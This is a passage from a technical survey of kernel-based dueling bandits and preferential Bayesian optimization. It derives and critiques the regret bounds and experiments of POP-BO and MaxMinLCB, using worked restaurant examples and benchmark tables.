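Logistic estimation accounts for both the opponent and the uneven noise. It fits the utility function that makes the observed answers most probable, with a penalty for complexity. In Ben Yahmed and colleagues' kernel version, each past duel reduces the uncertainty in proportion to the sigmoid's slope at the estimated difference. A near-tie therefore counts about 14 times as much as a duel with an estimated difference of four stars. The norm assumption also applies to $f$ itself again, so the learner needs no separate one for the win rates.

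The later kernel methods take this approach. The first step was POP-BO, a 2024 algorithm by Xu, Wang and colleagues, which builds its confidence set from the likelihood of the answers and bounds the regret of both actions in each duel. Kayal and colleagues then proved regret of order $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ from binary answers, which improves the bound that Kirschner and Krause obtained from richer feedback by a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$.

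## Optimistic search with likelihood-based confidence sets (POP-BO)

Xu and colleagues designed POP-BO (Principled Optimistic Preferential Bayesian Optimization) for the dueling problem on a continuous set, which Gaussian process researchers call preferential Bayesian optimization. They describe its guarantee as the first bound on cumulative regret in that field. Unlike the earlier bounds by Mehta and colleagues and by Kirschner and Krause, it covers both actions in each duel and needs only answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the usual assumptions that $f$ has norm at most $B$ and that the action set is closed and bounded.

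### From likelihood to a confidence set

Let $w_i$ be the winner and $l_i$ the loser of duel $i$. The log-likelihood of a candidate utility function $g$ is the logarithm of the probability that $g$ gives to all the answers so far:

$$\ell_t(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log s\big(g(w_i) - g(l_i)\big).$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat{f}_t$ is the function with the largest $\ell_t(g)$ among those with norm at most $B$. Without the norm bound there might be no maximum, because if the answers never contradict each other, each doubling of the utilities makes every answer more probable.

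The confidence set contains the functions that explain the answers only slightly worse than the estimate does:

$$\mathcal{C}_t = \big\{ g : \|g\|_k \le B, \;\; \ell_t(g) \ge \ell_t(\hat{f}_t) - \eta_t \big\}.$$

With a margin of $\eta_t = 1$, the set contains every function under which the observed answers are at least $e^{-1} \approx 37\%$ as probable as they are under the estimate. Statisticians call such a set a likelihood-ratio confidence set.

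The true function should be in the set because, on average, no other function explains the answers better. A wrong function can overtake it only by luck, and the margin has to allow for that luck. Xu and colleagues bound it for one fixed function, then extend the bound to a finite list of functions chosen so that every member of the norm ball is within $\epsilon$ of some function on the list. The length of the shortest such list is the covering number $N$. The resulting margin is

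$$\eta_t = \sqrt{32\, t B^2 \log \frac{\pi^2 t^2 N}{6\delta}} + C \epsilon t$$

for a constant $C$, and with it the set contains $f$ in all rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof takes $\epsilon = 1/T$, which keeps the last term below a constant.

### From the set to an error bound

The learner needs to know how wrong a function in the set can be about a utility difference. A function with nearly the best likelihood must predict win probabilities close to the true ones on the pairs already shown. Dividing by the smallest slope of the sigmoid turns errors in probability into errors in utility, which gives the elliptical bound: with high probability, every $g$ in $\mathcal{C}_t$ satisfies

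$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \Big( \big(g(x_i) - g(x_i')\big) - \big(f(x_i) - f(x_i')\big) \Big)^2 \le \beta_t.$$

The division contributes a factor of $\kappa^2$ to $\beta_t$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature constant for the largest difference that the norm bound permits, $2B$. (The published lemma multiplies by the squared slope, but the last step of its proof divides by it.) A second noise term in the same proof contributes roughly another factor of $\kappa$. Regret depends on $\sqrt{\beta_t}$, so it includes a factor of about $\kappa^{3/2}$, which is already around 400 for $B = 2$.

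The elliptical bound covers only past pairs. To reach a new pair, Xu and colleagues treat the utility difference as one function on pairs, the sum of a function of the first action and a function of the second. The matching kernel is additive:

$$k\big((x,x'),(y,y')\big) = k(x,y) + k(x',y').$$

Putting this kernel into the ridge regression formula for uncertainty gives a value $\sigma_t(x,x')$ for every pair. Both $g$ and $f$ have bounded norm, and they nearly agree on the past pairs, so they can disagree about a new pair only as far as it differs from those pairs:

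$$\Big| \big(g(x) - g(x')\big) - \big(f(x) - f(x')\big) \Big| \le 2\big(2B + \sqrt{\beta_t/\lambda}\big)\, \sigma_t(x,x').$$

Xu and colleagues warn against reading $\sigma_t$ as a posterior standard deviation, because the learner never observes a noisy value of the difference.

The additive kernel is loose because it treats the same action in first and second place as unrelated. Before any data, it therefore assigns an uncertainty of $\sqrt{2}$ to a duel between an action and itself, even though the difference in value is always zero. The dueling kernel assigns zero uncertainty to such a duel.

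### The algorithm and its regret

In each round POP-BO does the following:

1. Take the previous round's new action as the reference, $x_t' = x_{t-1}$.
2. Choose the action that could beat the reference by the most, according to some function in the confidence set: $x_t = \arg\max_x \max_{g \in \mathcal{C}_{t-1}} \big(g(x) - g(x_t')\big)$.
3. Ask which of the two the person prefers, and update the estimate and the set.

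Using the previous action as the reference saves effort when actions take time to try. For example, someone in an office who remembers the last temperature setting needs to experience only one new setting per comparison. This rule also simplifies the regret analysis. Every action except the first and last appears once as the new action and once as the reference, so the two sequences have the same total regret up to a constant, and it is enough to bound one of them.

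Let $g_t$ be the function that attains the maximum in step 2. If $f$ is in the set, $g_t$'s advantage for $x_t$ is at least the true advantage of $x^*$ over the reference. Hence

$$f(x^*) - f(x_t) \le \big(g_t(x_t) - g_t(x_t')\big) - \big(f(x_t) - f(x_t')\big) \le 2\big(2B + \sqrt{\beta_t/\lambda}\big)\, \sigma_t(x_t,x_t').$$

As in the GP-UCB proof, the uncertainties cannot stay large. Their sum over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{4(T+2)\gamma_T}$, with $\gamma_T$ now the information gain of the additive kernel. The regret is therefore of order

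$$\sqrt{\beta_T\, \gamma_T\, T}.$$

In the theoretical analysis, the final recommendation is the action from the round with the smallest error bound. This action's shortfall is of order $\sqrt{\beta_T \gamma_T / T}$.

### Searching over functions with a convex program

Step 2 looks impossible to compute, since the inner maximum runs over an infinite-dimensional set of functions. But the likelihood depends only on the values of $g$ at the $t+1$ actions shown so far. Collect these values in a vector $Z$, and let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between the actions. By the representer theorem, the function of smallest norm that takes the values $Z$ is a weighted sum of kernels centred on those actions, and its squared norm is $Z^\top K^{-1} Z$. The maximum-likelihood problem becomes

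$$\max_{Z} \; \ell_t(Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z^\top K^{-1} Z \le B^2,$$

which is convex because the log-likelihood is concave and the constraint describes an ellipsoid. To test a candidate $x$, the learner adds its value $z$ as one more unknown and maximises $z$ minus the reference's value. The norm constraint now includes $x$, and a second constraint keeps the log-likelihood within $\eta_t$ of its maximum. This problem is convex too.

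Consider again the restaurants on a line from mild to hot, with a squared exponential kernel of lengthscale 1. Let $B = 2$ and $\eta_t = 1$. The learner starts at position 0 and then shows positions 1, 3 and 2, each against the one before. The person prefers 1 to 0, 1 to 3, and 2 to 3. The log-likelihood is

$$\log s\big(g(1) - g(0)\big) + \log s\big(g(1) - g(3)\big) + \log s\big(g(2) - g(3)\big),$$

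and with $Z = (g(0), g(1), g(2), g(3))$ the similarity matrix is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.61 & 0.14 & 0.01 \\ 0.61 & 1 & 0.61 & 0.14 \\ 0.14 & 0.61 & 1 & 0.61 \\ 0.01 & 0.14 & 0.61 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Maximising the likelihood subject to $Z^\top K^{-1} Z \le 4$ gives $Z = (0.03,\ 1.34,\ 0.86,\ -0.71)$. Under these utilities the three answers have probabilities 0.79, 0.89 and 0.83, and a joint probability of 0.58. The confidence set keeps every function of norm at most 2 that gives the answers a joint probability of at least $0.58/e = 0.21$. It excludes the zero function, which represents a person who is indifferent to everything and gives the answers a joint probability of only 0.125. The estimate also gives position 1 a 62% chance of beating position 2, although the person never compared them.

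In the fourth round, position 2 is the reference. Here are three of the candidates:

| Candidate | Estimated utility | Estimated lead over position 2 | Largest lead within the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | −0.83 | 2.14 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 0.49 | 1.77 |
| 6 | −0.02 | −0.87 | 2.43 |

Among whole-number positions from 0 to 6, POP-BO picks 6. None of the answers gives information about position 6, so the confidence set includes a function with a very high value there. Position 1 has the highest estimate, but it is only one lengthscale from the reference, so the norm bound alone limits the difference between the function's values at the two positions to 1.77.

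The outer search over $x$ is not convex. Xu and colleagues use a grid in low dimensions. Above four dimensions, they optimise $x$ and the utilities jointly with a general-purpose solver, started from several random points. The regret proof assumes that step 2 finds the best action exactly, but this solver can miss it. On a personal computer, one update took an average of 11 seconds in seven dimensions and 18 seconds in twelve.

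### Where the rate of T^(3/4) comes from

In GP-UCB's bound for numerical feedback, the counterpart of $\sqrt{\beta_T}$ grows only with the information gain. In POP-BO, $\beta_T$ inherits the $\sqrt{t}$ in the likelihood margin and is of order $\sqrt{T \log(TN)}$. Taking the square root and multiplying by $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ gives

$$R_T \approx T^{1/4} \cdot T^{1/2} = T^{3/4}$$

for the linear and squared exponential kernels, up to logarithmic factors. (For Matérn kernels the exponent is larger, and the theorem requires a smoothness that grows with the square of the dimension.) The recommended action's shortfall shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many comparisons.

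The weaker feedback from comparisons doesn't explain the extra factor of $T^{1/4}$, although Xu and colleagues attribute it to that. They consider higher regret reasonable because a preference can be inferred from two numerical values, but the values can't be recovered from a preference. This is true, but the lost information only multiplies the number of comparisons needed by a constant, however long the search goes on. Comparing two equally good actions gives as much Fisher information about their utility difference as measuring that difference numerically with variance 4. Larger differences give less information, by a factor that $\kappa$ limits. Kayal and colleagues later proved that comparisons match the order-optimal sample complexity of numerical feedback for common kernels.

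The $\sqrt{t}$ comes from the proof. Xu and colleagues use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to bound how far the log-likelihood of a wrong function $g$ can exceed that of $f$. This inequality bounds a sum of $t$ random terms using only their largest possible size, here $4B$. The proof therefore doesn't use the fact that the log-likelihood of $g$ falls relative to that of $f$, on average, whenever their predictions differ.

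A standard argument uses that fact. Each answer multiplies the likelihood ratio of $g$ to $f$ by a random factor whose expected value under the true model is 1. The ratio is non-negative and starts at 1, so the probability that it ever exceeds $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the log-likelihood lead of $g$ therefore never exceeds $\log(1/\delta)$. For $B = 2$, 10,000 comparisons and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 3.0, while the Azuma–Hoeffding bound is 1,958. Applying the same argument to the square root of the ratio bounds the errors in win probability. Together, the two steps reduce $\beta_T$ to order $\kappa^2 \log N$ and POP-BO's regret for the squared exponential kernel to $\sqrt{T}$ times logarithmic factors.

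Xu and colleagues also plot regret against time on logarithmic axes and interpret a slope close to 3/4 as confirming the theory. The runs last only a few dozen rounds, too few to show how regret grows for large $T$. They also set the margin to $\sqrt{t}$ by hand, which may have influenced the slope.

### Experiments

Xu and colleagues compared POP-BO with three methods that had no regret bounds:

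- Dueling Thompson sampling, which González and colleagues introduced in 2017, picks actions by their average chance of beating the others, in effect the Borda function.
- A method by Takeno and colleagues (2023) uses a skew Gaussian process and samples only functions that agree with every past answer.
- Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, choose the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. They prove that this is the best choice one step ahead if the answers contain no noise.

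The first test used 30 functions drawn from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel. POP-BO received the true lengthscale and a norm bound 1.1 times the true norm. It had the lowest cumulative regret of the four methods, and qEUBO's was more than 2.5 times as high. Their final recommendations were closer in quality. qEUBO's was slightly better than the one POP-BO's theory prescribes, but POP-BO did better than qEUBO when it recommended the maximiser of $\hat{f}_t$ instead. The skew Gaussian process method got stuck in local optima because it treated noisy answers as certain. POP-BO took 0.09 times as much computing time as dueling Thompson sampling, qEUBO took 0.21 times as much, and the skew Gaussian process method took 0.07 times as much.

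The second test used seven standard functions for global optimisation, all two-dimensional and most with many local optima. These are the mean shortfalls of the recommended action after 30 comparisons, over 30 runs:

| Function | Dueling Thompson sampling | qEUBO | Skew Gaussian process | POP-BO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beale | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| Branin | 1.35 | 0.71 | 2.20 | 0.31 |
| Bukin | 1.45 | 0.59 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
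| Cross-in-Tray | 1.56 | 2.03 | 1.79 | 1.38 |
| Eggholder | 3.08 | 3.11 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Holder Table | 3.21 | 3.20 | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| Levy13 | 2.36 | 1.06 | 1.29 | 0.35 |

POP-BO has the lowest mean on six of the seven test functions, but the runs varied a lot. Judging by the published standard deviations, its lead over the runner-up exceeds two standard errors only on Beale and Levy13. The standard deviations are also doubtful, because those for dueling Thompson sampling and qEUBO are identical on five of the seven functions, and were identical on all seven in Xu and colleagues' preprint. In a further test on the six-dimensional Ackley function, qEUBO had lower cumulative regret, while POP-BO made a slightly better recommendation.

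The thermal comfort experiment used simulated answers, drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. The utility came from the Predicted Mean Vote model, a standard formula for how warm or cold people feel. The learner adjusted air temperature and air speed. Over 30 runs, qEUBO's final recommendation was slightly better than POP-BO's, but its cumulative regret was almost twice as high. Cumulative regret probably matters more for a heating system that learns while people are in the room. With radiant temperature and humidity as additional controls, qEUBO improved fastest at first but then oscillated.

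The experiments use a smaller margin than the theorem requires, so they test a more aggressive algorithm. On the standard functions, Xu and colleagues set $B = 6$ and the margin to $\eta_t = \sqrt{t}$, which is 5.5 after 30 comparisons. At 95% confidence, the theorem requires a margin of at least 596. Thirty answers can lower a function's log-likelihood by at most about 360 when $B = 6$, so with the theorem's margin the confidence set would still contain every function in the norm ball, and the answers would not affect the choice of action. Xu and colleagues found that too large a $B$ slows convergence, and they suggest starting with a guess for $B$ and doubling it when the likelihood looks too low.

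## A kernel on pairs and a leader–follower choice of actions (MaxMinLCB)

POP-BO measures uncertainty with an additive kernel and uses the previous action as its reference. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) instead uses the dueling kernel, which represents only utility differences, and its algorithm, MaxMinLCB, picks the two actions of a duel together.

### The dueling kernel

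Mercer's theorem lets us write any kernel as an inner product of feature vectors, $k(x,x') = \phi(x)^\top \phi(x')$, and any function in its RKHS as $f(x) = \theta^\top \phi(x)$ with $\|f\|_k = \|\theta\|$. A utility difference is then

$$f(x) - f(x') = \theta^\top \big( \phi(x) - \phi(x') \big),$$

which is linear in the difference of the two feature vectors. The inner product of two such differences is the dueling kernel:

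$$k_D\big((x,x'),(y,y')\big) = \big(\phi(x) - \phi(x')\big)^\top \big(\phi(y) - \phi(y')\big) = k(x,y) + k(x',y') - k(x,y') - k(x',y).$$

Take the restaurants on a line from mild to hot, with the squared exponential kernel of lengthscale 1. For the duel of position 1 against 0 and the duel of position 1 against 3, the value is

$$k(1,1) + k(0,3) - k(1,3) - k(0,1) = 1 + 0.011 - 0.135 - 0.607 = 0.269.$$

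The kernel value is positive, so a win for position 1 over position 0 raises the estimated chance that position 1 also beats position 3. Swapping the two actions in one of the duels changes the value to −0.269. A duel between an action and itself has a kernel value of 0 with every other duel.

Let $h(x,x') = f(x) - f(x')$. Adding a constant to $f$ leaves $h$ unchanged, so several functions in the RKHS of $k$ may produce the same $h$. The norm of $h$ under the dueling kernel equals the smallest norm among these functions, which is at most $\|f\|_k$. The bound $B$ on the norm of $f$ therefore also bounds the norm of $h$ without a new assumption, whereas the bound that Borda regression needs requires one.

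Pásztor and colleagues prove that the two norms are equal if every eigenfunction of $k$ averages to zero over the action set. Under that condition, the RKHS contains no constant except zero, so only one function can produce a given $h$. The Matérn and squared exponential kernels don't meet this condition. Both are positive everywhere, so their leading eigenfunction never changes sign and cannot average to zero. The paper mistakenly says that translation-invariant kernels such as the Matérn kernel meet the condition automatically on symmetric domains, but this doesn't affect the regret analysis, which only needs the norm of $h$ to be at most $B$.

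### Logistic regression on pairs

With the dueling kernel, a comparison becomes an ordinary classification example. The input is the pair $z_i = (x_i, x_i')$ and the label $y_i$ is 1 if the person prefers $x_i$. The learner minimises the regularised logistic loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \Big[ -y_i \log s\big(h(z_i)\big) - (1-y_i) \log\big(1 - s(h(z_i))\big) \Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2} \|h\|_{k_D}^2.$$

The sum is the negative log-likelihood that POP-BO also uses. POP-BO limits the norm with a hard constraint, while this loss charges for it. By the representer theorem, the minimiser is a weighted sum of kernels centred on past duels,

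$$h_t(\cdot) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_i \, k_D(\cdot, z_i),$$

so the search over functions reduces to a search over $t$ numbers. Setting the gradient to zero shows what these numbers mean. They can be taken as $\alpha_i = \big(y_i - s(h_t(z_i))\big)/\lambda$, so a duel whose result the estimate finds surprising receives a large weight.

In the example from the previous section, the person prefers 1 to 0, 1 to 3, and 2 to 3. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights $\alpha_i$ are 0.62, 0.41 and 0.54. The estimated win probabilities for these results are 0.69, 0.79 and 0.73, so the least expected result has the largest weight. The utility estimate is $f_t(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \big(k(x,x_i) - k(x,x_i')\big)$. Up to a constant, it equals 0.07, 0.86, 0.51 and −0.49 at positions 0 to 3.

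The published finite-dimensional form of the loss contains an error that matters for implementation. The squared norm of the weighted sum above is $\alpha^\top K_D\, \alpha$, where $K_D$ is the dueling kernel matrix of the past duels. Pásztor and colleagues print $\|\alpha\|^2$ instead, and Kayal and colleagues repeat the error. The two expressions agree for all $\alpha$ only if $K_D$ is the identity matrix.

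Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the only answer so far is that the person prefers position 1 to position 3. The estimated utility difference is 0.61 with the correct penalty, which uses the function norm, and 0.88 with the printed one, which uses the plain norm. If the answer instead compares two restaurants a tenth of a lengthscale apart, the estimates are 0.005 and 0.00005. The plain norm therefore makes differences between unlike restaurants too large and those between similar restaurants far too small. The confidence band below holds for the minimiser of the loss with the function norm.

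### The confidence band

The uncertainty of a pair $z = (x,x')$ follows the ridge regression formula, with pairs in place of actions and $\lambda\kappa$ in place of $\lambda$:

$$\sigma_t^2(z) = k_D(z,z) - k_t(z)^\top (K_D + \lambda\kappa I)^{-1} k_t(z).$$

Here $k_t(z)$ lists the dueling kernel values between $z$ and the past duels. A large $\kappa$ makes each answer reduce the uncertainty by less. With probability at least $1-\delta$, in all rounds and for all pairs,

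$$\big| s(h_t(z)) - s(h(z)) \big| \le \beta_t\, \sigma_t(z), \qquad \beta_t = 4LB + 2L\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{\lambda}\Big(\gamma_t + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)},$$

where $L \le \frac14$ is the largest slope of the sigmoid and $\gamma_t$ is the information gain of the dueling kernel, computed with $\lambda\kappa$. Pásztor and colleagues compute $\kappa$ from differences up to $B$, but two utilities can differ by as much as $2B$. For $B = 2$, this raises $\kappa$ from 9.5 to 56.6.

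The estimate has no closed form, so the proof works with the gradient of the loss. For any function $g$, let

$$G(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} s(g(z_i))\, k_D(\cdot,z_i) + \lambda g.$$

The gradient at $h_t$ is zero, which means that $G(h_t) = \sum_i y_i\, k_D(\cdot,z_i)$. Subtracting $G(h)$ for the true function leaves

$$G(h_t) - G(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \varepsilon_i\, k_D(\cdot,z_i) - \lambda h, \qquad \varepsilon_i = y_i - s(h(z_i)).$$

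Each $\varepsilon_i$ is the unpredictable part of an answer and has mean zero. A concentration inequality bounds their weighted sum by a term of order $\sqrt{\gamma_t + \log(1/\delta)}$, in a norm that gives less weight to directions the learner has already explored. The inequality holds even when the learner chooses duels based on earlier answers. The last term is small because $h$ has norm at most $B$.

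The gradients of the estimate and the true function are therefore close, and it remains to show that the functions are close too. The sigmoid's slope between any two relevant values is at least $1/\kappa$, so this step introduces a factor of $\kappa$. Cauchy–Schwarz then bounds the error at a particular pair in terms of $\sigma_t(z)$, and the factor $L$ converts this error in utility into an error in probability. If the norm of $h_t$ exceeds $B$, the proof first replaces $h_t$ with a function inside the norm ball. Pásztor and colleagues skip this replacement in their experiments.

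The band is far too wide to use as stated. With $B = 2$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, $\beta_t$ is at least 10. The learner would have to repeat a duel more than half a million times to know its win probability to within 0.1, whereas Hoeffding's inequality for a single pair requires 150 repetitions. Part of the looseness comes from treating every answer as if it were as noisy as one from a duel between evenly matched actions. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) gives an inequality that weights each observation by its variance and, like this one, depends on the information gain instead of the number of features.

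### Choosing a leader and a follower

The band gives each ordered pair a lower confidence bound on the probability that the first action wins, $\text{LCB}_t(x,x') = s(h_t(x,x')) - \beta_t\sigma_t(x,x')$, and an upper bound $\text{UCB}_t(x,x')$ with a plus sign. MaxMinLCB uses them as follows:

1. Keep the set $\mathcal{M}_t$ of actions that could still be the best, which are those with an upper bound of at least 0.5 against every opponent.
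2. For each action $x$ in $\mathcal{M}_t$, find the opponent in $\mathcal{M}_t$ against which $x$ has its lowest lower bound.
3. Choose as leader $x_t$ the action for which this lowest value is highest, and as follower $x_t'$ the opponent found for it.
4. Ask which of the two the person prefers, then update the estimate and the band.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, one in which the first player moves knowing how the second will respond. (Pásztor, Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, later treat preference optimization itself as a sequential game.)

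Suppose three restaurants have estimated utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0, and the half-widths of the band are 0.10 for A against B, 0.22 for A against C and 0.20 for B against C. All three could still be the best. Their lower bounds are:

| First action | Against A | Against B | Against C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

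The leader is A and the follower is B. If the estimates are right, this duel adds 0.15 to average regret in utilities. Picking the most uncertain pair, or the pair with the highest upper bound (0.93), would instead give A and C, a duel that adds 0.45.

MaxMinLCB chooses the follower optimistically. Since $\text{UCB}_t(x',x) = 1 - \text{LCB}_t(x,x')$, the opponent that minimises the leader's lower bound also has the highest plausible chance of beating the leader. POP-BO picks its challenger by the same principle, so only the choice of leader is new. Once A's lower bound exceeds 0.5 against both rivals, neither belongs to $\mathcal{M}_t$, and the algorithm compares A with itself from then on.

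The nested search over leaders and followers takes a lot of computation, and such problems are NP-hard in general, even with linear functions. Pásztor and colleagues check every pair on a finite grid, or about 76,000 ordered pairs for 275 restaurants. In the experiments, they also search over all actions instead of $\mathcal{M}_t$, and they conjecture that the regret guarantee would still hold.

### The regret bound

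Write $\omega_t$ for the half-width of the band at the chosen pair. If the band is valid, $x^*$ is in $\mathcal{M}_t$, and the follower's lower bound is at least as low as that of $x^*$. The leader's regret in win probability therefore satisfies

$$P(x^* \succ x_t) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac12 - \text{LCB}_t(x_t, x^*) \;\le\; \tfrac12 - \text{LCB}_t(x_t, x_t') \;\le\; 2\omega_t.$$

The last step holds because $x_t$ is in $\mathcal{M}_t$, so its upper bound against the follower is at least 0.5 and the lower bound is only $2\omega_t$ below that. (The proof that Pásztor and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024 reverses an inequality at this point. Their revision of December 2025 uses the argument given here.)

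The follower cannot be much worse than the leader, because the leader's lower bound against it is at most 0.5. The true probability that the leader wins is then at most $0.5 + 2\omega_t$. Pásztor and colleagues convert this into a utility difference of at most $2\kappa\omega_t$ and add it to the leader's regret. Summing the widths over all rounds, as for GP-UCB, gives regret of order

$$\kappa^2\, \gamma_T \sqrt{T}$$

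up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds for every $T$ at once, so the learner need not know in advance how long the search will last.

The width $\beta_t$ contributes a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa}$, the regularisation inside $\sigma_t$ contributes another $\sqrt{\kappa}$, and the follower's regret contributes a factor of $\kappa$. The last factor can be avoided. For $u \ge 0$, the function $s(u) - \frac12$ is concave and equals zero at $u = 0$, so its value at a sum is at most the sum of its values. This bounds the follower's regret in win probability by $2\omega_t + 2\omega_t$ without converting to utilities.

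With this change, the bound is of order $\kappa\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$. For $\kappa = 56.6$ and $\gamma_T = 10$, and ignoring other constants, the published bound falls below the trivial limit of $T/2$ after about 4 billion comparisons, and the improved bound after 1.3 million. Kayal and colleagues later removed $\kappa$ from the leading term with a different algorithm.

For smooth kernels, MaxMinLCB's regret bound grows more slowly in $T$ than POP-BO's, by a factor of $T^{1/4}$. Pásztor and colleagues call the rate optimal, which is true up to logarithmic factors for the squared exponential kernel. But the best possible rate for Matérn kernels is $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$, and for rough Matérn kernels the bound is vacuous, as is the classical GP-UCB bound.

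### Does the logistic model help?

The first experiment tests the estimator and its band without any choice of pairs. Each round the learner picks one action and sees a binary answer that is 1 with probability $s(f(x))$, as if the opponent always had a utility of zero. Four versions of the optimistic rule differ only in how they model the answers. The test function is Ackley, a two-dimensional function with a central peak surrounded by ripples, with its utilities rescaled to $[-3,3]$. After 2,000 rounds, the mean regret over 20 random seeds was:

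| Model | Regret |
|---|---|
| Kernel logistic regression | 24 |
| Kernel ridge regression on the outcomes | 96 |
| Separate estimates for each action | 480 |
| Linear logistic regression | 1,810 |

The kernel accounts for most of the improvement over separate estimates, and the logistic loss reduces regret by another factor of four. The largest possible regret is $s(3) - s(-3) = 0.905$ per round, or 1,810 over 2,000 rounds, so the linear model must have shown the worst action in every round to get its score. A linear utility always has its maximum on the boundary, but the best actions on Ackley are in the centre.

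Among the seven test functions, logistic regression also had lower regret than ridge regression on Hölder, Matyas and Rosenbrock, but ridge regression did better on Branin (45 against 75) and Michalewicz (175 against 284), and slightly better on Eggholder. Pásztor and colleagues tuned the kernel settings for both models, but they also tuned $\lambda$ and $B$ for the logistic model over twelve combinations, which gave it more chances to fit the task. They fixed $\beta_t$ at 1 for both, far below the theoretical width. Ridge regression on single actions also avoids the changing opponents that make it difficult to use on real duels, so the comparison may understate the value of the logistic model there.

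### Comparing rules for choosing pairs

For duels, Pásztor and colleagues gave the same logistic estimate and confidence band to six selection rules:

- Doubler draws one action at random from those it chose in an earlier phase, and pairs it with the action that has the highest upper bound against it.
- MultiSBM takes the previous round's new action as the reference instead. With a shared confidence band, this is the same rule as POP-BO's.
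- RUCB draws the reference at random from the actions that could still be the best.
- MaxInP shows the most uncertain pair among those actions.
- IDS is Kirschner and Krause's rule, which weighs expected loss against information.
- MaxMinLCB is the leader–follower rule.

The table gives the mean regret in win probabilities after 2,000 duels over 20 seeds, with standard errors:

| Task | MaxMinLCB | MultiSBM | RUCB | IDS | Doubler | MaxInP |
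|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 104 ± 13 | 89 ± 13 | 101 ± 14 | 163 ± 22 | 114 ± 9 | 340 ± 2 |
| Matyas | 125 ± 5 | 106 ± 7 | 106 ± 6 | 128 ± 5 | 136 ± 4 | 136 ± 6 |
| Rosenbrock | 27 ± 4 | 25 ± 5 | 58 ± 7 | 58 ± 13 | 44 ± 12 | 109 ± 2 |
| Ackley | 56 ± 2 | 65 ± 0.5 | 84 ± 0.7 | 111 ± 9 | 72 ± 2 | 120 ± 1 |
| Eggholder | 113 ± 6 | 134 ± 3 | 213 ± 40 | 141 ± 12 | 154 ± 4 | 230 ± 34 |
| Hölder | 141 ± 26 | 136 ± 15 | 200 ± 28 | 132 ± 15 | 154 ± 3 | 204 ± 20 |
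| Michalewicz | 138 ± 14 | 155 ± 10 | 269 ± 46 | 188 ± 21 | 183 ± 11 | 260 ± 40 |
| Yelp | 175 ± 22 | 199 ± 25 | 214 ± 22 | 255 ± 22 | 263 ± 28 | 409 ± 15 |

MaxMinLCB has the lowest mean regret on only four of the eight tasks, although Pásztor and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms the other rules. Its lead over the runner-up exceeds two standard errors on Ackley and Eggholder. MultiSBM, which is POP-BO's selection rule, has lower regret than MaxMinLCB on the other four tasks, Hölder and the three smooth functions at the top of the table. Its advantage is clear on Matyas. MaxMinLCB and MultiSBM are the only rules that are never far behind the best one.

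Pásztor and colleagues explain their results by saying that MaxMinLCB suits functions with many local optima and steep slopes. The Ackley function is weak evidence for this because all the rules chose from a uniform grid of 100 points, which on a square means ten by ten. With the edges of Ackley's domain included, the points are 1.1 apart, while the function's ripples repeat at intervals of 1. The grid therefore skips over the ripples, and the values at its points form a single hill.

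The regret bounds predict little about these results. MaxInP's published bound has the same order in $\gamma_T$ and $T$ as MaxMinLCB's and is smaller by a factor of order $\kappa$, but MaxInP has the highest regret on six tasks in the table and ties for the highest on a seventh. This is because it keeps selecting uncertain pairs even when one of the two actions is probably poor.

### The Yelp benchmark

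The last row of the table comes from the restaurant data that Kayal and colleagues later reused. Pásztor and colleagues kept Philadelphia restaurants with at least 500 reviews and users who had reviewed at least 90 restaurants. They joined the remaining reviews of each restaurant into one text and embedded it with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model. They treated each user as a separate problem with the same set of restaurants.

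The utilities are star ratings, but there are only 2,563 reviews for the 5,500 combinations of 20 users and 275 restaurants, so at least 53% of the ratings are missing. Pásztor and colleagues filled these in by collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's rating from the ratings of users with similar tastes. They then generated the comparisons from the ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, rather than collecting them from users.

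MaxMinLCB's regret was 175, against 199 for MultiSBM, a difference of less than one standard error. The benchmark does show that the computation is feasible with 32-dimensional embeddings and that a kernel on text can support useful recommendations, even though the ratings were not designed to fit a particular RKHS. It is less informative about new users, because the embeddings include reviews that the 20 users wrote, so a restaurant's vector may already reflect the opinion the learner has to estimate.

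### Low regret and useful training data

In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), MaxMinLCB selects pairs of responses from a pool of language models for preference training, and a judge scores the responses. The preferred response in each pair had a mean score of 4.86, against 4.52 under random selection, but the rejected response averaged 4.68, against 3.56. The mean gap within a pair was therefore 0.18, compared with 0.96 under random selection, which leaves the trained model with little contrast to learn from. A low-regret algorithm is supposed to end up comparing good actions with each other. This suits a person who has to use the options being compared, but it can produce poor data for training a model afterwards.

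## Eliminating actions in rounds (MR-LPF)

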